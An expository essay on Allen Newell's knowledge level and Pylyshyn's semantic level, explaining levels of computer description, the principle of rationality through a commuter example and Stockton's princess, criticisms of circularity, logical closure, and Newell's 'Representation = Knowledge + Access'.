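# Newell's knowledge level and Pylyshyn's semantic level: describing a system by what it knows

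## Levels of description in a computer, and the dispute about knowledge

The knowledge level describes an intelligent system by what it knows and what it wants, without reference to its program or hardware. Allen Newell, an American computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University, proposed it at Stanford on 19 August 1980, in the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Zenon Pylyshyn, a Canadian cognitive scientist who had commented on a draft of the address, argued in the same years for a very similar top level of description, which he called the semantic level. He wanted to explain human thought, and he held that psychology cannot state its generalizations without describing people's beliefs and goals.

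Newell and Pylyshyn both borrowed from computer engineering the idea that one machine can be described at several levels, one above another. A small program is enough to show how these levels work.

### One program, described five times

Suppose a mail-order shop runs a program that adds postage to the price of an item and prints the total. If the price is 2 and the postage is 3, it prints 5. Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, lists the levels at which an engineer can describe the computer as it does this.

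The lowest level of description is the device level, which covers only electrons moving through components and magnetic domains changing direction. The circuit level, one step up, covers currents and voltages, such as a high voltage on one wire and a voltage close to zero on the wire next to it. Neither description contains a number recognisable as a price.

At the logic level, the engineer reads a high voltage as 1 and a low one as 0, so a set of voltages can represent a binary number. Small circuits called gates add 010 (2) and 011 (3) digit by digit from the right: 0 and 1 give 1, then 1 and 1 give 0 with 1 to carry, and the carried 1 becomes the leftmost digit. The result is 101, which is 5. The upper part of the logic level, called the register-transfer level, describes operations on whole strings of bits. At that level, one line describes the same addition: an adder combines the contents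 of two registers (small stores inside the processor), and a third register receives the sum.

The next level is the symbol level, also called the program level, where the description is the text the programmer wrote, such as TOTAL = PRICE + POSTAGE. Newell places another level, the configuration level, to the side of the others. It describes a computer as processors, memories and switches with amounts of data flowing between them. At this level, the shop's program is a few bytes being sent to a printer.

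### What makes something a level

In Newell's account, a level is more than a degree of detail. It has a medium, which the system processes, and components, which do the elementary processing. Its laws of composition determine how components combine into a system, and its laws of behaviour determine how the system acts, given its components and structure. His entries for two neighbouring levels are below, with examples from the shop's program.

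| Aspect | Register-transfer level | Symbol level |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Bit vectors, such as 010 | Symbols and expressions, such as PRICE + POSTAGE |
| Components | Registers and functional units, such as an adder | Memories and operations, such as addition |
| Laws of composition | Transfer paths from one component to another | Designation and association: symbols stand for things and link to one another |
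| Laws of behaviour | Logical operations | Sequential interpretation: the machine carries out instructions in order |

The familiar levels also share some properties, which Newell spelled out because his new level would not fit them easily. A system's full specification, starting state and inputs determine what it will do. The behaviour of the whole comes from each component acting locally on whatever reaches it. Variety comes from combining a few kinds of component into many different structures. The medium is passive, so 101 stays in its register until some component changes it.

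Each level can be defined without reference to the others. A programmer can write and correct the shop's program with no knowledge of gates, and a logic designer needs little electrical theory. Each aspect of a level can also be defined in terms of the level below. PRICE is a location in memory, its value is a string of bits, and the plus sign is a short series of transfers through the adder. The register-transfer system that supports a symbol level in this way is the computer's architecture. Newell regarded neither kind of definition as more fundamental, but both must exist and they must agree. If the manual gives a result as 5 and the adder produces 7, the machine is faulty or the manual is wrong.

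Reduction leads down to a particular machine, but a very different machine could do the same sum. Augusto (2021), in *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems*, works 2 + 3 on a Turing machine, the abstract computer that Alan Turing described in the 1930s. Its head moves along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. This machine has no adder and does no binary arithmetic. The tape starts with 11, a blank and 111. The head passes over the first two 1s, writes a 1 in the blank, continues to the first empty cell, steps back and erases the last 1. After eight steps the tape reads 11111.

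Newell held that levels are more than convenient ways of leaving things out. Anyone can ignore how an object looks and record only its mass, and this works for every object. Moving up a level does not always work. An arbitrary electronic circuit generally has no logic-level description. The amplifier in a radio, for instance, can be described well in currents and voltages, but its voltages vary continuously, and labelling some of them 1 and the rest 0 produces no set of gates whose laws predict what the amplifier does next. In the technical-report version of the address, *The Knowledge Level* (1981), Newell added that an arbitrary register-transfer system, one level further up, need not have a symbol-level description either. A digital clock, for example, has none because it can count but cannot be programmed.

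Each level therefore describes a smaller class of systems than the level beneath it, and whether a machine belongs to the class depends on how the machine works. Nobody could have known in advance that a given level would have any physical examples. Newell observed that the levels with examples also have a technology, meaning routine ways of building a system to a specification, and that engineers cannot add levels between the existing ones just by thinking of them. He allowed that levels are approximations. For example, if a fault flips the middle digit of 101, the shop's program prints 7 for a reason that cannot be found in the program.

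The argument sets a useful condition on any proposed new level, which is that some systems must lack it. The amplifier shows that the logic level meets this condition. The case is less clear at the top of the hierarchy, where Newell planned to add his new level. He conceded that the configuration level, already there, is closer to a pure abstraction than to a true level.

### Symbols, and programs with knowledge in them

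Newell had already made a large claim about the symbol level in the lecture he and his colleague Herbert Simon gave when they shared the 1975 Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975) proposed that the kind of machine that can be intelligent is a physical symbol system. Such a machine holds a changing collection of expressions, along with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. An expression is a structure of symbols, and a symbol is a physical pattern.

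The definition depends mainly on two notions, designation and interpretation. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. POSTAGE designates a stored number because the total depends on that number through the symbol. A system *interprets* an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process. Newell and Simon also required, among other things, that a symbol be able to designate any expression and that there be practically unlimited room for expressions.

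Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that a machine of this kind has the "necessary and sufficient" means for general intelligence. By "necessary" they meant that any system with general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. By "sufficient" they meant that any such system, if large enough, can be organized to show general intelligence, with roughly the scope of human action. They compared the hypothesis to the biological doctrine that all living things consist of cells, and they granted that it could be false. Even if it is true, it only identifies a class of machines. That class includes both the shop's computer and a medical adviser, and the hypothesis doesn't specify what either of them knows.

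By 1980 knowledge had become artificial intelligence's selling point. The draft announcement of an *AAAI Tutorial* (1980) presented "expert systems" as an important product of the field, with uses in medical diagnosis, chemical analysis and geology, and its writer asked colleagues for a stronger sales pitch. The best-known example was MYCIN, a Stanford University program that advised physicians on which drugs to give for bacterial infections.

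*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes MYCIN's two main parts. The knowledge base held medical facts and associations, mostly as rules of the form "if there is evidence that A and B are true, conclude that there is evidence for C". The inference engine was a general procedure for using such rules, and it mainly worked backwards from a goal. To find out about C, it looked for a rule that concludes C. If that rule depended on B, it looked for a rule that concludes B, and if B depended on A and no rule led to A, it asked the physician. Because the two parts were separate, the project's two medical experts, a clinical pharmacologist and an infectious-disease physician, could state rules at a meeting, see the consequences in a working program and object to particular steps. The builders believed that no earlier program had held so much specialized knowledge and kept it so separate from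 the reasoning procedures.

A program of this kind was a "knowledge-based system", a phrase that came into general use only around 1975. MYCIN's builders still put "knows" in quotation marks when they described what the program knew about medicine. Their caution was reasonable, because a rule in a knowledge base does nothing by itself. As Newell pointed out, a data structure represents something only because the procedures that use it treat it consistently as doing so. By then "representation" had an almost technical meaning, but "knowledge" was a loose word for "whatever it is that a representation has".

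### The quarrel over logic

Newell saw several signs of confusion behind this loose usage. One was that his colleagues credited representation with near-magical power. His example was the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. A program that tries every arrangement has far too many to search. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Since each domino covers one square of each colour, the covering is impossible. Describing the board by colour thus makes the proof very short. Nobody had found a reasonable way to make a program look for this better description, and many inferred that finding it must require a new kind of intelligence. Newell thought they were treating representation as a homunculus, a little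 man inside the machine who does the real thinking.

An older dispute concerned logic. In 1965 Alan Robinson published resolution, a method for proving theorems by computer in first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some". The program adds the denial of the theorem to its premises and keeps combining statements until it reaches a contradiction. Many researchers believed that they now had a general method of mechanical reasoning. Within about five years it was clear that resolution could not prove theorems that people find hard or handle tasks such as planning a robot's movements. "Uniform procedures will not work" became the slogan, and researchers turned to new programming languages, such as Planner and Conniver, which had goals, search and pattern matching built in.

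A widespread feeling remained that logic is bad for artificial intelligence. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1982) describes a conflict between theorem proving and problem solving that began in 1965 and had not ended when he wrote. He calls himself a partisan and admits that his dates are rough. By his account, researchers also argued from 1970 to 1980 about whether to store knowledge as procedures or as statements.

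Newell thought people had confused two uses of logic. One is as a way for a machine to reason, and the failures of the 1960s suggested that this often works badly. The other is as a way for an analyst to establish exactly what knowledge a data structure contains, which requires logic however the machine reasons. Newell once publicly told John McCarthy, the field's leading advocate of logic, that logic was a tool for analyzing knowledge and not for an agent's reasoning, but McCarthy "denied it flat out".

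Moore (1982), in *The role of logic in knowledge representation and commonsense reasoning*, argued that only systems based on logic had so far dealt with incomplete knowledge. For example, a program may have the information that a box is red or blue inside, but not which, and a data structure that simply pictures the box has to pick a colour. Nils Nilsson, a later AAAI president, defended a logical approach to the whole field, but Pentland and Fischler, in *A More Rational View of Logic*, found his doctrine far too extreme. McDermott (1987), who had promoted the logical programme and helped to write a textbook around it, gave it up because he no longer believed that much of reasoning can be analysed as deduction, even approximately. If he was right, a list of what follows logically from a system's data is a poor guide to what the system will conclude.

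### Eighty answers

The last sign Newell discussed was a survey. In 1978 Ronald Brachman and Brian Cantwell Smith asked researchers on knowledge representation what they thought they were doing, using a questionnaire that took an hour or more just to read. It survives as Smith (1978), in *How Is a Knowledge Representation System Like a Piano?* In a question central to the dispute, they gave two lists and asked between which two things "representation" holds. The first list contains the world, a person's thinking about the world, the language the person uses, and an abstract thing called knowledge about the world. The second contains a program's data structures, the interpreter that works on them, and the behaviour that results. Taking one item from each list gives twelve possible answers, and respondents could also combine answers or reject the lists.

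Smith expected the survey replies to show either a shared conception or a few distinct ones, and thought it unlikely that they would show no coherence. Newell counted about 80 replies, many of them written on behalf of entire projects and about ten single-spaced pages long. Brachman and Smith reported "an astounding range and variety of opinions" in *Special issue on knowledge representation*. Newell found no consensus on any substantive question, nor even a clear set of issues that could be used to organize the disagreement. One respondent called standard practice in the area the scandal of AI. Four years later, Meltzer (1984) still cited the survey in a presidential address to a European conference as evidence that the field had practically no common view.

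The survey result needs some care, because Newell thought the questions imprecise and Smith had warned beforehand that no survey can prove a discipline has no structure. Still, the respondents disagreed about what a representation of knowledge represents, even though they built such representations for a living.

Newell was not troubled by this disagreement, since sciences often pass through periods of diversity. But he noticed that everyone was arguing about representation and hardly anyone about knowledge, so he asked, "What is it that a system has, when it has knowledge?" He answered by proposing another level of description above the symbol level.

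Programmers wrote the rules and data structures of the programs in this dispute, whereas today's best-known AI systems are neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds the products and another stored number b, and applies a fixed function f to the sum. Its output is therefore f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The weights ordinarily stay the same while the network is in use, but the units' outputs, called activations, change with every input. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly makes small adjustments that tend to reduce the network's errors on examples. A language model is a neural network, often with many billions of weights, that first learns to predict the next word or piece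 of a word in a very large amount of text. Its developers then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Such a model can complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", although no programmer typed in that fact and the model contains no line that reads like one of MYCIN's rules.

People say that the model knows the capital of France, much as they would say that MYCIN knew about infections or that the shop's program knows the cost of postage. The machinery is very different in each case, so what is a person claiming about a system when they say it knows something?

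## Newell's knowledge level and the principle of rationality

Newell answered that the person is describing the system at a distinct level. His knowledge level hypothesis is that this computer systems level lies immediately above the symbol level, with "knowledge as the medium and the principle of rationality as the law of behavior". He called it a hypothesis because he held that levels exist in nature, not just in how engineers talk, so the claim that there is another one could, like any scientific claim, turn out to be anything from "dead wrong to slightly askew".

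Newell also thought that people use the knowledge level constantly. Someone who says "Sure, he'll fix it. He knows about cars" assumes that a man has some knowledge and wants the car to run, and predicts what he will do without knowing how his brain produces the behavior. The knowledge level hypothesis turns this habit into a theory with definite parts.

### The parts of an agent

At the knowledge level, the system is an agent. Suppose Clara has to get to work on a wet morning. She has a physical body, through which she acts on her surroundings and they act on her. For simplicity, Newell treated the body as a set of actions. Clara can walk, cycle, take a bus or take a taxi. The knowledge-level description includes the fact that she can cycle, but not how she keeps the bicycle upright.

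An agent also has a body of knowledge. This resembles a memory, because the agent keeps what it knows and can add to it by acting. But it has no capacity, addresses or format, since how a system encodes its knowledge belongs to the symbol level. Clara knows that the 8:10 bus will get her to work on time. At the knowledge level, it makes no difference whether she remembers a sentence, a picture of the timetable or a friend's advice.

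The remaining part is a set of goals. A goal is also a body of knowledge, about a state of affairs in the world, such as Clara being at her desk by nine. Goals differ from the rest of what she knows only in that she tries to bring them about.

Like the other levels, the knowledge level can be defined both on its own and in terms of the level below. Newell pairs the definitions as follows:

| Knowledge level | What corresponds to it at the symbol level |
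|---|---|
| Agent | The whole symbol system |
| Actions | Symbol systems with transducers, the devices that carry signals in and out |
| Knowledge | Symbol structures together with the processes that use them |
| Goals | More structures and processes of the same kind, holding knowledge of what the agent wants |
| Principle of rationality | The whole process of solving problems |

The table has no row for laws of composition because the knowledge level has none. Every agent has these same parts, and nobody can build a more complicated agent by connecting them differently. Newell admitted that this was a surprise, since at the lower levels different behaviour comes from different structures. At the knowledge level, a locksmith and a burglar have the same structure and may share most of their knowledge of locks, but they behave differently because their goals differ. Newell defined the level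 this way so that an observer could predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its internal workings.

Basden (2001), in *The Knowledge Level – A Philosophical Enrichment for the Next Twenty Years*, doubts that the contrast is so sharp. He points out that content makes a difference at the lower levels too. The shop's program supports this, since it prints a different total when only the price changes. He adds that knowledge can have a structure of its own. Both points are fair, but a real difference remains. A programmer can change either the structure of a program or its data, while an observer at the knowledge level can change only what the agent knows, wants and can do.

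### The principle of rationality

A single law, the principle of rationality, connects an agent's knowledge and goals to its actions. If an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. The principle does not specify a mechanism for making this selection or define a best action.

Here, "selects" means adds to a set of candidate actions, which Newell called the selected set. The agent then performs an action from that set. The limits of its body and resources restrict what it can perform, but they affect the selected set only if the agent knows about them. If a strike has stopped the buses and Clara hasn't heard, taking the bus remains in her selected set, and an observer should expect to find her at the bus stop.

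Two auxiliary principles deal with cases that the main one leaves open. *Equipotence of acceptable actions* applies when several actions serve one goal. If the agent knows that A₁ and A₂ both lead to goal G, it selects both. *Preference of joint goal satisfaction* applies when the agent has several goals. If two goals each give a set of selected actions, the effective set contains only the actions in both. Newell's reason was that achieving two goals is better than achieving either alone.

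Suppose that Clara knows the following about her four ways of getting to work in the rain.

| Action | On time | Dry | Saves money | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | no | no | yes | yes |
| Bicycle | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Bus | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Taxi | yes | yes | no | no |

If her only goal is to be on time, the selected set is {bus, taxi, bicycle}. Equipotence puts all three in the set, and nothing in the principle favours one over another. If she also wants to stay dry, the set for that goal is {bus, taxi}, and the intersection is {bus, taxi}. An observer can now rule out walking and cycling but cannot choose between the other two. If she wants to save money as well, the three sets together give

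{bus, taxi, bicycle} ∩ {bus, taxi} ∩ {walk, bicycle, bus} = {bus}.

The observer predicts that the agent will take the bus, because the agent wants to save money. Newell expected that general goals like this, such as keeping down cost or effort, would often determine the choice between actions that serve the task equally well.

If Clara wants to get some exercise instead of saving money, the set for that goal is {walk, bicycle}, and the intersection is empty. Walking would make her late and wet, cycling would make her wet, and neither the bus nor the taxi would give her any exercise. The principle and its two auxiliaries now yield no prediction, although the observer has as much information about Clara as before. Basden reports a warning by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich that such predictions are extremely sensitive to small errors about an agent's goals. In this example, a mistake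 about one of the three goals can determine whether the observer gets a definite prediction or none.

The law has an unusual form for a computer systems level, because it connects all of Clara's knowledge and goals to her action in a single step. In the shop's computer, by contrast, each gate and register responds only to what reaches it. Newell pointed to similar laws in physics. One is Fermat's principle of least time, that a ray of light takes the quickest path between two points. A physicist can use it to calculate how far the ray bends on entering water, without tracing the light point by point. Such laws are compatible with ordinary causal ones. Newell noted that the comparison is limited, because Fermat's principle picks out an extreme value, the least time, and his own principle has no such quantity.

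### The princess and the tiger

An obvious way to resolve Clara's case is to consider which goal she prefers. Newell allowed an observer to extend the idea of a goal to include preferences between states of affairs, even when a preference doesn't come from knowing that one state better serves a higher goal. If Clara cares more about staying dry than about exercise, the observer drops the exercise goal and expects her to take the bus or the taxi. If she cares more about exercise, the observer expects her to take the bicycle, which still gets her there on time.

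The principle needs a further extension because an agent often does not know whether an action will succeed. One method is to choose the action with the highest expected value. Suppose that being on time is worth 10 to Clara and being late is worth nothing, that the bus costs her 1 and the taxi 4, and that she thinks the bus is punctual eight times in ten and the taxi nine times in ten. The bus then has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 and the taxi 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, so she takes the bus. Another method is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Newell took these ideas from game theory, econometrics and decision theory, and did not claim them as his own.

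Newell denied that any extension of the principle of rationality could make it always determine the action, and he illustrated this with Frank Stockton's short story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A king discovers that his daughter has a lover and sends the man into an arena with two identical doors. One hides a tiger that will kill him, and the other hides a lady he will marry. The princess finds out which door is which, and that the lady is her chief rival in beauty. She nods slightly towards one door, and her lover goes straight to it. Stockton ends the story by asking what was behind it.

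The man is easy to describe at the knowledge level. He wants to live, he believes the princess has shown him the safe door, and he opens it. The princess is harder to describe, because her goal of keeping him alive selects the lady's door and her goal of keeping him from her rival selects the tiger's. The intersection of the actions selected by her goals is empty, as it was for Clara, and more information about the doors would not help, because she already has all of it. Newell concluded that "the dilemma belongs to the princess", not to the scientist who is trying to describe her. She evidently settled it, but the way she did so may not have a knowledge-level description.

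Newell called the knowledge level radically incomplete, meaning that whole ranges of behaviour may have no description at this level and can be described only at the symbol level or below. He was not referring to occasional failures, such as a program failing because of a faulty circuit. A full specification at one of the lower levels leaves no such gaps.

In economics, the standard way to remove the gap is to give the agent a complete utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome so that any two can be compared. If the princess gives "alive and married to my rival" a 3 and "dead" a 2, she indicates the lady. Newell rejected this approach in a footnote. He argued that such systems work because they give the agent a complete set of preferences that directly settles every choice. In his view, they abandon the attempt to connect actions to goals through what the agent knows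 about its situation.

This criticism is too sweeping when applied to decision theory in general, because Clara's knowledge still matters in the calculation about the bus. If she learns that the bus is punctual only four times in ten, its value falls to 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, and she takes the taxi. The objection is much stronger against the numbers for the outcomes. Before the princess nods, nothing an observer could learn about her love or jealousy would determine whether the figures should be 3 and 2 or 2 and 3. The observer would have to wait for the nod and then choose numbers that agree with it.

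Basden thinks an observer can do better than this. If the princess is generous, we expect her to send her lover to the lady, and if she is proud or jealous, to the tiger. Such expectations are useful even though they are uncertain, and Basden complains that Newell treats prediction as all or nothing. In Newell's terms, jealousy is a preference between outcomes, which his extended principle already allows. But Newell denied that every agent must have a preference strong and definite enough to settle every conflict.

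Basden's other complaints are more serious. If an observer has to add some symbol-level detail to make a prediction, he argues, the theory should specify how much. If the prediction requires all of it, the knowledge level is redundant. He also argues that the symbol level is incomplete in the same way. His example is a program that stores a value in memory, releases the memory too early and later reads the value back. Another program has used the space in the meantime, so the value has changed, and the change cannot be explained in terms of variables and values. The example is less damaging than it looks, because the program contains a mistake that a programmer can find and correct, whereas the princess has made no mistake. Newell answered the charge of redundancy on practical grounds: the knowledge level is an attempt to model an agent as well as possible from information outside it. Nobody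 in the arena can inspect the princess's brain, and if an incomplete description is the best available, people must accept it.

### What an observer ascribes

Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the principle of rationality yields the agent's behaviour. He granted that this might look like a "reverse, even perverse" way to define it. The definition concerns only what knowledge does, not what it consists of or where it is.

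Newell's definition also doesn't require knowledge to be true. Philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, so nobody can know something false. On Newell's definition, Clara at the bus stop during the strike "knows" that the bus will get her to work, because ascribing this knowledge to her explains why she is standing there. Newell accepted that, from a philosopher's standpoint, artificial intelligence deals only with belief, and wrote that his theory shares the field's general indifference to problems of absolute certainty.

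At the computer's other levels the medium is physical, and an engineer can point to the voltages that make up 101. Newell held that nobody can point to knowledge in this way, because no finite structure could contain it. In his example of a chess position, a player might ask whether the queen can take the pawn now, whether it can next move, or whether it can if the bishop moves or if the rook is ever taken. A good player can act on the answer to any of these questions, and the list of them has no end.

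The difficulty also appears when we try to write the knowledge down. Newell suggested treating each element as a link between means and ends, which says that in a given state of the world, a given action leads to a given goal. All of an agent's knowledge would then be a giant table of such links. Even Clara's table is unmanageable. If twenty yes-or-no facts about the morning could affect her journey, there are 2²⁰ possible mornings, or about a million. With four actions and three goals, her table needs more than twelve million rows. Newell thought that the table for any interesting agent would be infinite, so the agent must produce rows as it needs them. A machine physically contains structures and processes that can do this, and its knowledge is everything they could in principle produce.

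An obvious objection is that the agent and the chessboard are both finite. Newell answered that an observer who knows nothing about the agent's processing cannot set a limit in advance on which facts the agent will be able to use. This argument is weaker when applied to the agent itself, since a particular machine may well have a limit that an engineer could discover by taking it apart. But the definition concerns what an observer can ascribe without taking the agent apart, and the argument is good enough for that.

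Newell's scheme therefore includes an observer as well as an agent. The agent really has a symbol system, S, which lets it behave as if it had certain knowledge K and goals G. The observer ascribes K and G to the agent, sees its surroundings and possible actions, and uses the principle of rationality to predict what it will do. The observer is also an agent, and its own symbol system, S′, gives it knowledge K′, which includes K, the fact that K is what the agent knows, and the corresponding facts about G. Both function without containing a physical object that is the knowledge.

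The observer can make the prediction without a theory of how the agent thinks. Clara's neighbour looks out at the rain, supposes that he has to be at her office by nine, wants to stay dry and is short of money, and uses his own brain to work out what he would do. He would take the bus, so he predicts that she will. The only special ability he needs is to suppose that he has her goals and say what he would do without doing it. Newell concluded that simulation is a central mechanism of the knowledge level, and used this to explain how such an abstract kind of description could be so common. Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher, had independently described a similar practice, which he called the intentional stance.

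Simulation works because the observer and the agent live in the same world and can mostly see the same things. It can go wrong when they know different things. Newell discusses an example from John McCarthy in which a program is told that Mary has the same telephone number as Mike, that Pat knows Mike's number and that Pat dialled it. The program should conclude that Pat dialled Mary's number, but also that it cannot tell whether Pat knows Mary's number. An observer who puts himself in Pat's place may wrongly assume that she also knows the numbers are the same. Newell thought the observer should model Pat as a separate agent with her own knowledge. He acknowledged that others had found harder cases, such as knowing only that Pat has either Mike's number or his address, but he did not think knowledge posed any special difficulty there.

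### Is the definition circular?

On this account, knowledge is what makes an agent's behaviour count as rational, and behaviour is rational if it follows from the agent's knowledge and goals. Basden quotes another critic, Gaines, who complains that Newell's notions of rationality, goals and knowledge are "circularly derivable from one another". Newell comes close to this circularity in his conclusion, where he describes knowledge as what makes the principle of rationality "work as a law of behavior".

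The worry is that no behaviour could count against the principle. If Clara takes a taxi when the neighbour expected her to take the bus, he can say that she did not know about the bus, or that she had stopped caring about money. For any action, an observer can invent a goal and ascribe the knowledge that the action leads to it. An observer could even say that a stone lying in a field has the goal of staying where it is and knows that doing nothing will achieve this. If that were enough, everything would have a knowledge level. The knowledge level would then fail the condition that some systems must lack it, which the radio amplifier example helped to establish for the older levels.

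The complaint matters for Newell because he was proposing a scientific hypothesis, and it must be possible for a hypothesis to be wrong. Young and West (2018), in *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level*, find that his principle seems identical to one the philosopher Karl Popper proposed for the social sciences. On their account, Popper accepted that the principle allowed accurate predictions but regarded it as a method of inquiry, not a description of what exists. The complaint would matter less for Popper, since a method of inquiry can rest on a convention.

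The best reply starts from Newell's passing remark that the principle of rationality is in effect a "functional equation for knowledge". An equation can be informative even if the unknown appears on both sides. For example, x = 10 − x fixes x at 5, although x = x is true of every number. A single action by Clara is like x = x, because almost any combination of knowledge and goals will account for it. Fewer combinations fit when the same one has to account for many actions, and when the observer has evidence for it that does not come from the action he wants to predict.

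Newell's scheme provides both kinds of evidence. Much of what an agent knows concerns surroundings that the observer can also examine. Goals are internal, but Newell described them as relatively stable, so an observer can infer them from earlier behaviour, and adults can sometimes say what they want. The neighbour can therefore settle on his description of Clara in advance. On a wet day, it predicts that she will take the bus. On a dry day, every action keeps her dry, so it allows either the bicycle or the bus, and a taxi would count against it. On a dry day with a bus strike that Clara has heard about, it allows only the bicycle.

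If she goes to the bus stop that morning, he may decide that she had not heard about the strike. He can test this excuse by telling her, because it implies that she will then go back for her bicycle. If she stays at the stop, he needs another excuse, and a description that needs a new excuse every morning predicts nothing. The stone fails for a different reason. It has no set of actions to choose from, and "knowing" a fact about the field would not change what it does, so ascribing knowledge to it adds nothing to saying that it stays put.

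On this reading, the principle can fail for a particular system. Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* defines a system as predictable at the knowledge level if an observer can use the principle of rationality to predict its behaviour. A commuter who picks her transport at random each morning is not predictable in this sense, even if an observer can explain last week's choices.

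Basden looks for a solution in what Newell called aboutness, the relation between a symbol and the thing it stands for. If an observer could establish independently what Clara's internal symbols are about, he could check what she knows without first assuming that she is rational. Newell's theory does not provide this check at the knowledge level, which he wrote assumes aboutness without explaining it. He left the explanation to the symbol level, with its account of designation, and to the levels below. Using that explanation to check Clara's knowledge would make claims about knowledge depend on inspecting the machinery, which the knowledge level was meant to avoid.

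The appeal to prediction keeps the definition from being empty, but radical incompleteness gives defenders of the theory an excuse that is hard to test. Whenever a prediction fails, they can say that the behaviour lies outside what the knowledge level covers. Newell gave examples of where the level works well and badly, but no general rule for drawing the boundary in advance. An observer can therefore refute a claim about Clara much more easily than the hypothesis as a whole.

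Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989), in *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, measure a system's intelligence by the degree to which it approximates a knowledge-level system, a definition they admit is "not uncontroversial". A perfectly intelligent system would bring everything it knows to bear on every goal. No physical system with limited resources can do that across a wide range of goals and a large body of knowledge, so every real agent falls short to some extent. Failures are therefore informative, but they have two possible causes. If Clara hears about the strike on the radio and still walks to the bus stop, she may never have taken the news in, or she may have known it and not thought of it as she left the house.

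## The difference between having knowledge and being able to use it

If Clara knew about the strike but didn't think of it, an observer can still ascribe the knowledge to her. In Newell's theory, she also knows things she has never thought about. Suppose she has stored three facts: the bus drivers are on strike today, no bus runs during a strike, and the 8:10 is a bus. It follows that the 8:10 will not run, and in Newell's sense she knows this too, even if she has not put the three facts together.

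Newell states that if an observer is willing to say that an agent knows a set of logical sentences, then the agent knows everything that can be inferred from all of them together, which is called the set's logical closure. An observer who cannot see how the agent reasons has to assume that it will make whatever inferences its goals require.

### The objection from axioms

Nobody knows all the consequences of a set of axioms, an objection to closure that Newell raised himself. In *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, Jago (2006) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians clearly learned something when the first proof appeared in the 1990s. But if the theorem follows from axioms they already accepted, closure implies that they had known it all along. Newell acknowledged that philosophers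 had considered closure many times and always abandoned it because counterexamples are so easy to find.

Newell kept it anyway, arguing that the knowledge level is only an approximation. It is good at predicting that someone can find her own bedroom, or add a column of figures if she knows arithmetic, but poor at predicting whether she will remember a telephone number she has just looked up, or what she will know about a new set of axioms after studying them briefly. Newell realized that calling a theory an approximation can excuse any failure. He replied that a second theory, the symbol level, describes how an agent searches for what it needs, and therefore where it will fall short.

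For example, a program can test whether a number is prime by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on as divisors, up to the square root of the number. Given 91, it finds the divisor 7 on the sixth trial. Given a twenty-digit prime, it may need ten billion trials, which take nearly three hours at a million per second. Both answers follow from what the program has encoded, but an engineer who has read it can predict that the answer for 91 will come at once and the answer for the twenty-digit prime will come too late for anyone who needs it within the hour.

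Newell's reply answers the objection for a machine that somebody can inspect. For Clara, it mostly shifts the problem to her program, which nobody has. Newell said that people without access to a program add a few rough assumptions about processing to a knowledge-level description: others forget, think less well under stress, and know a remote consequence only if they have worked it out. He found these mixed descriptions untidy but often better than pure knowledge-level ones, and he admitted that they provide no good way to determine which inferences a person will make.

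Closure is still useful as an upper limit. Newell's example is a programmer's remark that a chess program can't avoid a tie because it doesn't know about repetition of positions. If the program lacks the rule about repetition, a faster computer won't help, and somebody has to supply the rule. If it has the rule but runs out of time before applying it, a faster computer may be enough.

Contradictions remove even this limit. Suppose Clara has stored both "the office opens at nine" and "the office does not open at nine". From the first sentence, standard logic allows the inference "the office opens at nine or walking keeps me dry". The second sentence rules out the first half, so walking keeps her dry. The same two steps can prove any statement. By closure, Clara knows that each of her four actions achieves each of her goals, and the principle of rationality selects them all. Newell listed contradiction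 among the difficulties of using logic, and noted that in general no finite amount of effort will find or remove a contradiction. He mentioned two responses, devising new logics and using logic only within limits set by a larger system. But the difficulty also affects his own rule, because people often have inconsistent beliefs and still behave predictably.

### Knowledge plus access

Newell summed up the relation between the two levels in a slogan, "Representation = Knowledge + Access". A representation is a symbol system that encodes a body of knowledge, and access is the work of getting that knowledge out in a form the agent can use. The amount of work can be small for one part of the knowledge and large for another.

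Take a telephone directory of a million people, each with a different number, sorted by name. To find a person's number, a program compares the name with the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats the step with what remains. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, about 20 comparisons are enough. To find the person who has a given number, the program must read through the entries one by one, and on average it reads half of them. Storing the directory differently changes these costs:

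| Directory | Comparisons to find a number from a name | Comparisons to find a name from a number | Entries stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by name | about 20 | about 500,000 | 1 million |
| Sorted by number | about 500,000 | about 20 | 1 million |
| One copy of each | about 20 | about 20 | 2 million |

The knowledge is the same in every row. A person who reads one entry a second would find a number in about 20 seconds and a name in nearly six days, although nobody would say that the directory lacks the information about whose number it is. (Language models, too, can recall some facts in only one direction.)

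The same distinction applies to the chessboard with two opposite corners missing. By closure, anyone who understands the puzzle already knows that 31 dominoes cannot cover the remaining 62 squares. The difficulty is in reaching this knowledge. A domino can lie in 108 positions on the board, and there are about 10²⁷ ways to choose 31 of these positions. A well-organized program can discard most of these choices early, but the search grows so quickly with board size that it is hopeless on a 100-by-100 board.

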